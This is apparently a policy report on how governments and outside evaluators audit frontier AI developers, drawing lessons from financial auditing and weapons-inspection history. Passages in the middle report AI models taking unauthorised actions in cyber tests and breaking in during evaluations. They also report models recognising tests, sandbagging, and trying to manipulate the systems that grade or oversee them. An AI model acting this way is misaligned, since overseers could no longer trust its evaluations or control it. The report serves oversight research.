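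Some information goes only to the state. The company must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. It must also send the office regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. This second requirement covers some internal use that European law may not, because a company can use a model for months before releasing it.

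*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check what they claim. But the law's means of checking are limited. It does not require an outside audit, and it gives the Office of Emergency Services no inspectors with a right to enter a company and test its models. Officials can compare a company's published promises with its incident reports and with accounts from employees, whom the law protects as whistleblowers. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for each violation.

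Enforcement works best when a company has made a specific promise. If its framework commits it to testing whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and an employee reports that it skipped a test, the attorney general has a clear case. If the framework promises only to "consider" biological risks, there is little to enforce. Singer and colleagues expect California's decision about how much detail to demand in these frameworks to be one of the main influences on the law's effect. The maximum fine is also small for companies with revenues in the billions, although a public lawsuit could do them more harm by damaging their reputation.

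New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less time than California usually allows. But all three states' laws mainly produce information that companies write about themselves. A foreign government can read the published parts, but California's SB 53 doesn't set up a channel for sending it the rest.

### Britain tests by consent, China by registration

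Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, was set up without legal power to demand a model, so it depends on companies' consent. It can still be more open than its American counterpart. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) recounts that on 4 August 2026 the institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cyber tests. The actions caused no known harm.

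Both companies are American, which means a foreign government tested American models and published unwelcome results without a treaty. The European Commission obtained similar access before its enforcement powers began. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that on 1 June the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to the Mythos model. American developers are evidently willing to let some foreign officials examine their models. But a company can refuse the next request, and because both examples involve allies of the United States, they are little evidence of what a developer would show to China.

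China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, is the main body that examines AI services in the country. The government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a company to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm if its public service could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials can also inspect a service and require the company to explain its training data, labelling methods and algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of registered services, but these do not include test results.

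Unlike federal tests in the United States, the Chinese rules are binding, and officials apply them before a service reaches the public. However, they mainly cover the content a service gives the public, including on politics, so a model that is very good at writing code for cyberattacks could still pass. The measures also exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Like the European exemption for research, this leaves out the laboratory stage, which an international agreement would most need to cover.

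Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that American institutions write most of the standards for American products, that outsiders often cannot tell who carried out an assessment, and that access to a model like Mythos depends more on political alliances than on safety records. The complaint about secrecy is well founded, since the framework is unpublished. But a published list of Chinese services gives American officials no more evidence than Altman's description of his own company's review gives Chinese officials. Dong acknowledges that, from Washington's perspective, a safety pledge without outside verification offers little reassurance.

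### Evaluators inside the companies

Private organisations now have some of the deepest access to American developers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. METR can publish its reports without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

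OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each organisation examines an agreed part of OpenAI's work. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction. If an assessor found a serious problem two weeks before a model's release and agreed to wait a month, customers would use the model for two weeks before hearing about it.

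METR's staff may see as much as a bank examiner does, but a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR can publish criticism, as it did that October in a review of Anthropic's risk report, but it cannot fine Anthropic or stop a release. It has access because Anthropic invited it, whereas the EU regulation would give the Commission's experts comparable access without an invitation.

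The field is also small. METR works inside both companies. *Trust but Verify* has one author who works at Transluce, another who has moved to the California office that receives incident reports, and a third who has joined Anthropic. None of this is improper, and people with the right knowledge are scarce. But a government that wanted auditors with no recent ties to the industry would have few to choose from.

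### Which of these are national audits?

The table compares the arrangements that involve some examination of a developer or its models. "Foreign government" means any government other than the one running the scheme or, for private schemes, any non-US government.

| Arrangement | Binding? | Who appoints the examiner | What the examiner can see | What becomes public | What a foreign government receives |
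|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation under the AI Act | Yes | The European Commission | Anything relevant, including code, weights and employee-level access | The regulation requires no publication of evaluations | Nothing by right |
| US federal testing framework | No | The federal government | The model, for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it; other details are secret | Nothing, unless the government or the company chooses | Unknown |
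| External audit under the White House accord | No | The company | The accord does not specify | The accord requires nothing | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No routine examiner; state officials review reports | Frameworks, incident reports and summaries of internal risk | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions | The public documents |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | No | The British government | Whatever the company agrees to | Some results | The public documents |
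| Chinese security assessment and registration | Yes, for many public services | Chinese authorities | The service, and explanations of its data and algorithms | Lists of registered services | The public lists |
| METR at Anthropic | Only by agreement | Anthropic and METR | Roughly what employees see | METR's reports, with narrow redactions | The public reports |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Only by agreement | OpenAI and each assessor | An agreed part of OpenAI's work | The assessors' reports, possibly redacted or delayed | The public reports |

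When a company takes part in the American federal tests, its own government examines it, so the tests are national audits. The Chinese assessments of Chinese companies are national audits for the same reason. The two would be hard to combine in one agreement because the American tests mainly cover hacking and the Chinese ones mainly cover public content.

An EU evaluation of Mistral, a French developer, would be a national audit if the EU counts as its government for this purpose. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission is a foreign regulator that can examine them because they want to sell in the EU. Britain also tests their models as a foreign government, but with the companies' consent. Neither arrangement is a bilateral inspection in the sense of the chemical weapons treaty, because the United States has not agreed to it and has no matching right to examine European or British developers.

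SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. An investigation by California's attorney general might come close to a national audit, but California cannot vouch for developers in other states or make a treaty with China. The accord's external auditors and the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are private, since no government requires or authorises their work.

An international monitor checking the oversight of American developers today would find it hard to get evidence, because the national audit is secret, METR may know more than it can publish, and the authority with the strongest legal right to see the weights is in Brussels, outside the United States.

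## How can an outsider tell whether an AI audit was sound?

If the US government gave an international monitor its complete file on a new AI model, the monitor would still have to judge whether the evidence supported the government's verdict. Accountants face a similar task when they review each other's audits, which they can check part by part. A company makes a claim, such as "our profit last year was $40 million". The auditor judges the claim against criteria, in this case the accounting rules that define profit, using evidence such as contracts and bank records. The auditor then states a conclusion and the level of confidence the evidence justifies.

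An outsider who checks only whether a conclusion is correct can miss that the evidence for it was poor. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative in a survey about model use. METR also thought the survey revealed little about the risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence.

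### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors offer two levels of confidence. One is reasonable assurance, the standard for a company's annual audit. The auditor collects enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion, for example that the accounts fairly present the company's finances.

Limited assurance takes less work than reasonable assurance, and often consists mainly of questioning managers and looking for odd figures. The auditor accepts a higher risk of being wrong and concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest the accounts were materially misstated. Companies often use this kind of review for their quarterly accounts. Neither level of assurance is a guarantee or corresponds to a fixed probability that the auditor is right.

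Many AI safety findings are negative. An auditor could write "We found no sign that the model can help build a biological weapon" after six months of work or after one afternoon. To judge such a finding, a reader needs to know how thoroughly the auditor looked and what the auditor accepted without checking.

### Four levels of assurance for AI

In January 2026, Miles Brundage of AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, and his co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table shows what they would require at each level. They describe the costs as loose estimates.

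| Level | What the auditor can examine | Time and cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Answers from several versions of one system; a few internal documents; key staff | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Hidden systems and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Some of the internal workings of important systems; samples of logs; computing records; staff from several departments | Months; $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud and problems outside the samples |
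| AAL-3 (high) | All models, training data and safety-related communications; anything else the auditor considers relevant | Several years; several million dollars a year | Sabotaged monitoring equipment, tampered chips and collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4 (very high) | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, tests of the chips themselves and unannounced inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

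The lower two levels mainly catch mistakes and carelessness. At AAL-2, for example, auditors repeat some of the company's tests to confirm that it ran them as described, but they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 audit should detect most concealment. But Brundage and colleagues think that someone who expected the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat would not rely on such an audit when the stakes were very high.

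Only AAL-4, the highest level, is meant to convince a distrustful state. Brundage and colleagues call it "treaty-grade" and suggest that governments may need it to verify cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety. Several audit teams, chosen independently, would check the same company, and other specialists would try to defeat the verification system. The teams might have to include people from more than one country. If so, an audit by one government's own staff could not reach AAL-4, however competent the staff were.

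AAL-4 does not exist yet. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. Building equipment that both sides trust and persuading companies to open everything to outsiders are probably bigger obstacles than money, since a few million dollars a year is little for a company that spends billions on chips.

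A state might not need the same level of confidence in every claim. It could demand near-certainty that the tested model is the one on sale, but accept much weaker evidence about the quality of the company's management meetings. An audit report would therefore be more useful if it stated its confidence in each claim instead of giving the company a single grade.

### One claim, step by step

A national auditor might tell other countries, "This model was tested for biological weapons assistance before release and stayed below the threshold." An outsider would need to check almost every part of that claim.

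The first difficulty is knowing which model was audited. Developers keep many versions of a model, including internal ones and ones adapted for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may examine the best-behaved version while a riskier one runs elsewhere. The company can also change the product without changing the model, for instance by loosening a filter or giving the model a new tool. The auditor therefore has to check that the model and settings examined are the ones in use.

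"Tested for biological weapons assistance" could mean a written quiz or a study of how much the model helps people with realistic tasks. The result also depends on whether the safeguards were on, because a model that refuses every question will score zero even if it would be very helpful to somebody who got round the refusals. To find the worst case, auditors need a version without those safeguards.

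To check a claim that a model was tested "before release", the auditor needs dated records showing when the results arrived and when managers approved the release. If a company gave the model to selected customers in May, tested it in June and opened it to the public in July, it could say it tested the model "before release", although those customers had already been using it for a month.

Whether a model "stayed below the threshold" depends on several choices, including the number of tasks in the test. Suppose a test has 200 tasks, the threshold is 50 per cent, and the model completes 84 tasks, or 42 per cent. If the tasks are a fair sample, the usual 95 per cent margin of error gives a range of about 35 to 49 per cent, just below the threshold. With the same score on only 100 tasks, the range would be about 32 to 52 per cent, which includes the threshold, so the auditor would be less confident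 that the model was below it.

Marking errors could also change the result. If another AI model marked the 200 answers and wrongly rejected one correct answer in ten, the true score would be about 47 per cent, with a range of roughly 39 to 54.

The number of attempts can matter even more. A model with a 20 per cent chance of completing a task on each try has a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. Without lying, a company could report a result far below the threshold by counting only the first try, or well above it by allowing five. The company should therefore fix the threshold and the number of attempts before it sees any results.

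Anthropic has given other developers similar advice. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company recommends checking AI markers against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and recording the test settings so that others can reproduce the results. It also warns that scores can change with the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question.

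### What a second auditor would need

An outsider can repeat some of an audit (re-performance) only if the first auditor has kept the right material.

| Item | What the first auditor must see | What a second auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Proof that the tested and released models match | A preserved copy of the tested model, or secure access to it |
| Prompts | Every question and instruction, including failed attempts to draw out an ability | The full set, with the model's settings |
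| Tools | The software, databases and websites the model could use | The same tools, or saved copies if they have changed |
| Computing budget | The time, computing power and number of attempts allowed for each task | The same limits, and enough chips to repeat the test |
| Logs | Records of every run, including those the company abandoned | The original logs, protected against alteration |
| Scoring rules | The answer key, the marker's instructions, and the threshold with the date when the company set it | The same rules, and a sample of answers marked by experts |

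The second auditor could mark the answers again using only the logs and scoring rules. This would take little work and would reveal marking errors, but it would not reveal whether the company had invented the logs or tested a different model. Running the test again would help detect those problems. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the two scores will rarely match exactly, and the auditors should agree in advance how large a difference would need explaining. Even a perfect match would not show that the test was a good one, so the second auditor should also add some new tasks.

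Re-performance is harder when the second auditor works for a rival state, because the company will not want to hand over its model. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. This environment could also help confirm that the model under test is the one in use. They caution that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to resist a well-resourced government.

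Complete logs are hard to collect even when a company appears to be cooperating. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found the three break-ins by Claude models that it disclosed in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a group of transcripts, which staff noticed only while gathering material for METR. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious. An auditor who had accepted the original set would, in good faith, have reported only three incidents. Auditors should therefore find out how a company selected its logs and be able to search the full archive themselves.

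### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's review of October 2026 shows what a capable outsider can conclude from a company's own account. It concerned one part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which dealt with misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe in this way. The argument had eight main claims, including these:

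- The models probably could not do much harm without being noticed.
- Anthropic was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affected a model's behaviour everywhere.
- Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that Anthropic knew about, or that appeared only in particular situations.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. They call their review "relatively lightweight", and they did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that month. The review did less than AAL-1 requires in one respect, because an AAL-1 auditor would also test the system.

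METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said. But METR based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

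The reason for an audit's verdict matters more than the verdict. If a model is safe because its safeguards work, a more capable successor with the same safeguards may be safe too. But the verdict may not hold for the next model if the current one is safe because it lacks the ability to do great harm. A government told only that the risk is low would not know which reason it was relying on.

After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of a report, METR came to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version would have been too optimistic about one of the main safeguards, even if every published sentence was true. This is a strong reason to give an international monitor the full report, or at least a statement from someone who has compared the two versions. METR had an opportunity to make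 such a comparison in an earlier case, because Anthropic gave it both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change while it reviewed the text. The review's critical findings make this easy to believe. Still, readers would have more reason to trust a series of such reviews if the company had no veto, because outsiders cannot count the reviews a company blocks.

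### More access, less published evidence

In November METR published two more reports, based on much deeper access to Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes about 11 weeks of work using internal data and employee interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

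In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought these models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. The second finding could matter more to a foreign government, since an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

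The public can see little of the evidence behind these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

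Anthropic's reason is fair, and would apply even more strongly if the reader were a rival government. But when experts who have seen the data disagree about what it means, outsiders need more than an assurance that someone competent has examined it. A second team with the same access could at least report whether it agreed with the first.

### When models recognise a test

Unlike a financial ledger, an AI model may behave differently while it is being audited. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models have sometimes recognised that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. Anthropic thinks this may happen more often than researchers can detect. A model might also sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either on its own initiative or because people instructed it to.

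Low scores are less reliable than high ones. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or be hiding it. The claim about biological weapons depends on a low score, so it has this problem. The risk of a misleading low score is greatest when a government wants its own developer to pass and lets the developer see the questions in advance.

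IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic, in an October 2026 filing with the US financial regulator, disclosed incidents in which AI models, including its own, had tried to manipulate the systems that evaluate, grade or oversee them. AI models that assess other models had misbehaved too. An auditor should therefore keep the scoring system out of the tested model's reach and have people regrade some of the answers.

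More realistic tests should make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. Brundage and colleagues also expect auditors at AAL-2 to use access to a model's internal workings to look for sandbagging. These methods can make a low score more convincing, but auditors have no agreed way to determine how much of a model's ability a test has revealed. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that evaluation science was still at an early stage and that some important properties might remain impossible to verify, even with secure chips.

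### Who checks the auditors?

Financial auditors once largely supervised themselves. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other services to it. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

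American accountants need a state licence, and firms that audit listed companies must also register with the PCAOB. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years. In the European Union, large listed companies generally must change audit firms after ten years, although countries can allow extensions. The audited company still pays, but independent members of its board choose the auditor, and the auditor may not sell it certain other services, such as bookkeeping.

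The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits and read the working papers. In 2023 they found that the auditor had collected too little evidence to support its opinion in 46 per cent of the audits they examined. In 2024 the figure was 39 per cent overall and 20 per cent at the four largest firms. A company's accounts may be accurate even if its auditor did too little work, and the inspectors choose many audits because they look risky. Even so, these are high rates for a profession with licences, detailed rules and generations of experience. AI auditors have much less of all three, so a similar board would probably find serious faults in many of their early audits.

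The PCAOB has also inspected auditors in a rival state. For more than a decade, China prevented it from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020 Congress threatened to exclude Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if this continued, and in August 2022 the two sides reached an agreement. In its first inspections, the PCAOB reviewed eight audits by two firms and found serious deficiencies in seven. Chinese companies wanted American investors, which gave Beijing a strong reason to agree. The case is still encouraging for AI, because American inspectors examined the work of Chinese auditors without re-auditing the companies.

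### Which of these rules would work for AI?

Auditor rotation would transfer to AI audits if the person in charge changed every few years while the developer kept the same audit organisation. Changing the organisation would be much harder because so few are qualified, and it would conflict with the multi-year engagement that Brundage and colleagues want from a lead auditor at AAL-3.

Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for an AAL-3 audit. METR is already funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But Scripps News reports that AI companies have given it access and tokens (units of model use), which METR also uses for its own research and engineering. An evaluator can become as dependent on access as on fees. A government could reduce both kinds of dependence by charging all large developers a levy to fund audits, choosing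 the auditor itself and guaranteeing access by law.

Licensing would be useful because a careless evaluator can cause harm directly. All four incidents that Anthropic found happened in tests built by the same outside partner. A configuration error gave the models internet access, although they had been told they had none. A licensing examination could cover basic skills such as isolating a test from the internet. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several grades and separate qualifications for specialist fields.

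They also recommend a body modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its inspectors could start by checking whether an auditor had kept the logs, identified the right model and disclosed any financial ties. They would find it harder to decide whether the auditor had tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability, or whether the threshold was sensible. The PCAOB can call an audit deficient because accountants have detailed standards for the evidence they need. AI auditors have no agreed rules on how many attempts to allow, how realistic a test must be or how to rule out sandbagging, so two competent inspectors could read the same file and disagree about whether the audit was sound.

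## What if a government hides a breach by its own developers?

The most serious objection to relying on national audits is that a national auditor normally reports to its own government, which may prefer to keep a breach quiet. Even an excellent audit helps other countries only if they learn the result.

A government could gain from the breach, because a company that secretly trains a model above the agreed limit might give its country better cyber weapons or a lead in a valuable industry. If the company acted alone, the government might still report it to show good faith or to avoid a worse scandal later. If officials ordered the training, they would have neither reason to report it. They would also decide what to declare, and the auditor would examine only what they declared.

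### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's draft provided for on-site inspection, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed that provision from the final text, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The treaty still has no verification system, partly because, according to Harack and colleagues, the great powers thought that secret violations were unlikely to threaten their security seriously.

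At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, run by three ministries and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of agent within a year of receiving the order.

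Chas (2022) notes that the full extent of the Soviet programme emerged only after defections. In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet facility defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992 under American pressure. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories, but the talks on access collapsed in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote.

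A Soviet audit of Biopreparat would have been worthless to other countries, because the government issuing the report was running the programme. Leitenberg found that Soviet military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the rest of the leadership, so even a leader who wanted to report honestly might have got the facts wrong. The same could happen with AI if a defence ministry hid a project from the officials who dealt with the international monitor.

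### Iraq's undeclared buildings

The Soviet case cannot show whether inspectors would have found the programme, because the treaty provided for no inspectors. Iraq, however, had accepted IAEA safeguards as a member of the NPT, and IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), the inspected areas covered little more than a quarter of the site.

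Iraqi scientists used other buildings at Tuwaitha to separate plutonium and test equipment for enriching uranium. Iraq was also building or operating much larger plants elsewhere. The Washington Institute reports that the IAEA eventually found thirty sites with nuclear activity, of which Iraq had declared only Tuwaitha.

*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) describes the rules that explain much of this failure. Routine inspectors could go only to agreed points inside declared facilities. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed compelling evidence to do so, and governments regarded such requests as confrontational. Iraq also had no firm duty to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could legally build large plants in secret. An AI agreement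 would have a similar gap if states could wait until shortly before a training run to declare a new data centre.

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider powers there. The first team still found no proof of a secret programme, but it noticed that Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, had a much larger electricity supply than such a factory would need.

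The breakthrough came from reconnaissance photographs, which showed that Iraqis had dug up large discs near Tuwaitha immediately after the team left. The discs turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium. The next team followed the equipment to a military camp and arrived without warning. Guards refused to let the inspectors in, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment. In July 1991 Iraq declared its enrichment work and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium, none of which it had reported before.

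Supporters of national audits can fairly point out that the inspectors who missed Iraq's programme before the war worked for an international body. If international inspectors may visit only declared data centres, replacing them with national auditors barely changes the chance of finding a secret one. Either group would need wider access and some idea of where to look. The IAEA had neither in Iraq. In the year before the war, member states were intercepting purchases for Iraq's enrichment programme, but they gave the IAEA no evidence about particular sites. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have followed up a tip about Tarmiya anyway.

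One advantage of international inspectors is that they can report evidence a government wants to hide, as became clear in North Korea in 1992. The government said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single operation. The IAEA took its own samples at the declared plant, and they indicated several operations. American satellite images then showed two apparent waste stores that North Korea had tried to disguise. When North Korea refused access to them, the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council. The samples from a declared site had pointed towards undeclared activity, and a North Korean auditor would have been very unlikely to send them abroad.

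### How Iraq led to the Additional Protocol

Before 1991 the IAEA concentrated on whether declarations were correct, meaning that all declared material was where it should be. After Iraq, governments also paid attention to whether declarations were complete. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010) recounts the five-year review that followed. The IAEA's board approved the protocol in May 1997.

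Under the protocol, a state must describe much more of its nuclear industry, including some manufacturing that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can enter every building on a declared nuclear site, which would have made it much harder to hide the work at Tuwaitha. They can also ask for access to other places when they have a question or find an inconsistency in the state's declaration. The IAEA can test for traces of nuclear material away from declared facilities.

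Some states, including Argentina and Brazil, have declined the Additional Protocol. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that 137 of 188 non-nuclear-armed states had both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol in force at the end of 2024. Another 47 had only the agreement.

Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the successful negotiations partly to shared alarm about Iraq, which had just lost a war and could not influence the outcome. States negotiating over AI should not count on similar circumstances to help them add wider access later, such as a right to enter any building on a data-centre site.

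### How much would repeated audits help?

A simple model can separate the effect of a dishonest government from that of an undeclared site. Suppose a breach has occurred, and define five quantities:

- *c* is the chance that the breach lies within the activity that the national auditor examines.
- *d* is the chance that the auditor then finds it.
- *h* is the chance that the government reports what the auditor found.
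- *r* is the share of audits that an international monitor repeats.
- *e* is the chance that a repeat finds the breach.

Other countries can learn of the breach in two ways. The auditor may find it and the government report it, with probability *dh*. If that fails, the monitor may happen to repeat this audit and find the breach, with probability *re*. Both ways require the breach to lie within audited activity. If the chances are independent, the overall probability that others find out is:

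*P* = *c*[*dh* + (1 − *dh*)*re*]

In this invented example, the audit covers most activity (*c* = 0.9) and the auditor is good (*d* = 0.8). When the monitor repeats audits, it repeats a quarter of them (*r* = 0.25) and finds 80 per cent of the breaches in those (*e* = 0.8).

| Government | No repeats | A quarter of audits repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Usually reports breaches (*h* = 0.9) | 0.65 | 0.70 |
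| Usually hides them (*h* = 0.2) | 0.14 | 0.30 |

Repeat audits add little if the government is honest, but they roughly double the chance of detection, from 0.14 to 0.30, if it is dishonest. Even a national auditor who found every breach (*d* = 1) would raise that chance only to 0.32, because the government would still suppress most of the findings. Repeating half the audits instead of a quarter would raise it to 0.45.

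If *c* is zero, *P* is zero whatever the other values are. Even if the monitor repeated every audit perfectly, it would learn nothing about a laboratory that no auditor visited. A government that orders a breach can also choose where it happens, so it can reduce *c* towards zero.

The assumption of independence is probably too optimistic, because doctored logs that deceived the national auditor might deceive the monitor too. If this halved *e*, the 0.30 would fall to 0.22. A government that hides findings may also obstruct its auditors, which would lower *d*.

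For AI, only *r* is reasonably easy to know, because states can set it in the agreement. Researchers could estimate *d* and *e* by planting known breaches in practice audits and counting how many the auditors find. But *h* and *c* depend on what a government would do if it had something to hide, which no exercise can measure. The model is therefore useful for comparing safeguards, but not for predicting how often anyone would catch a real breach.

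To encourage honest reporting, Baker and colleagues suggest treating a government's failure to report a breach on its own territory as a possible sign of complicity, since it can reasonably be expected to notice the breach before an international body does. In the example, when a breach lies within audited activity, the honest government fails to report it 28 per cent of the time, mostly because its auditor missed it. The dishonest government fails to report it 84 per cent of the time, three times as often. One unreported breach would therefore justify further questions, but it would be weak grounds for sanctions.

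### Proving that something is absent

A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it has no equivalent way to prove that it lacks one, because others can always suspect a project they have not seen. Leitenberg gives an example from the Cold War. After the United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, a double agent falsely told the Soviet Union that the work was continuing in secret. Soviet intelligence apparently never found a site where it could be taking place, but the United States could not easily have proved that no such site existed.

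Harack and colleagues describe a partial solution that relies on the limited supply of AI chips, which every project needs. If a country has a known number of chips and can account for nearly all of them, any hidden project must be small, and inspectors would not have to search every building.

Chips suit this method because so few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces almost all of the most advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction. This could work even if a developer spread its training over many small sites.

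The main gap is in the chips already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to an owner. Further work could probably trace all but roughly a million of the rest. That remainder sets a rough but very high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

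### Satellites and electricity

Researchers often measure the size of data centres in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre in the sample above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 of the chips fit in a 12-metre container.

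Electricity records have a similar limit. A power company can see a constant load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also produce such loads. A government could also bypass the grid. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and note that some naval reactors can generate that much.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that outsiders cannot rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. How much this matters depends on the agreement's limit. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 100,000 H100s would need nine to ten months to reach the 10²⁷ operations in the two-state example, and 10,000 would need about eight years, so a cluster small enough to hide easily would be too slow to be very useful. But if better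 algorithms made a model trained with 10²⁶ operations equally dangerous, the smaller cluster could train it in under ten months.

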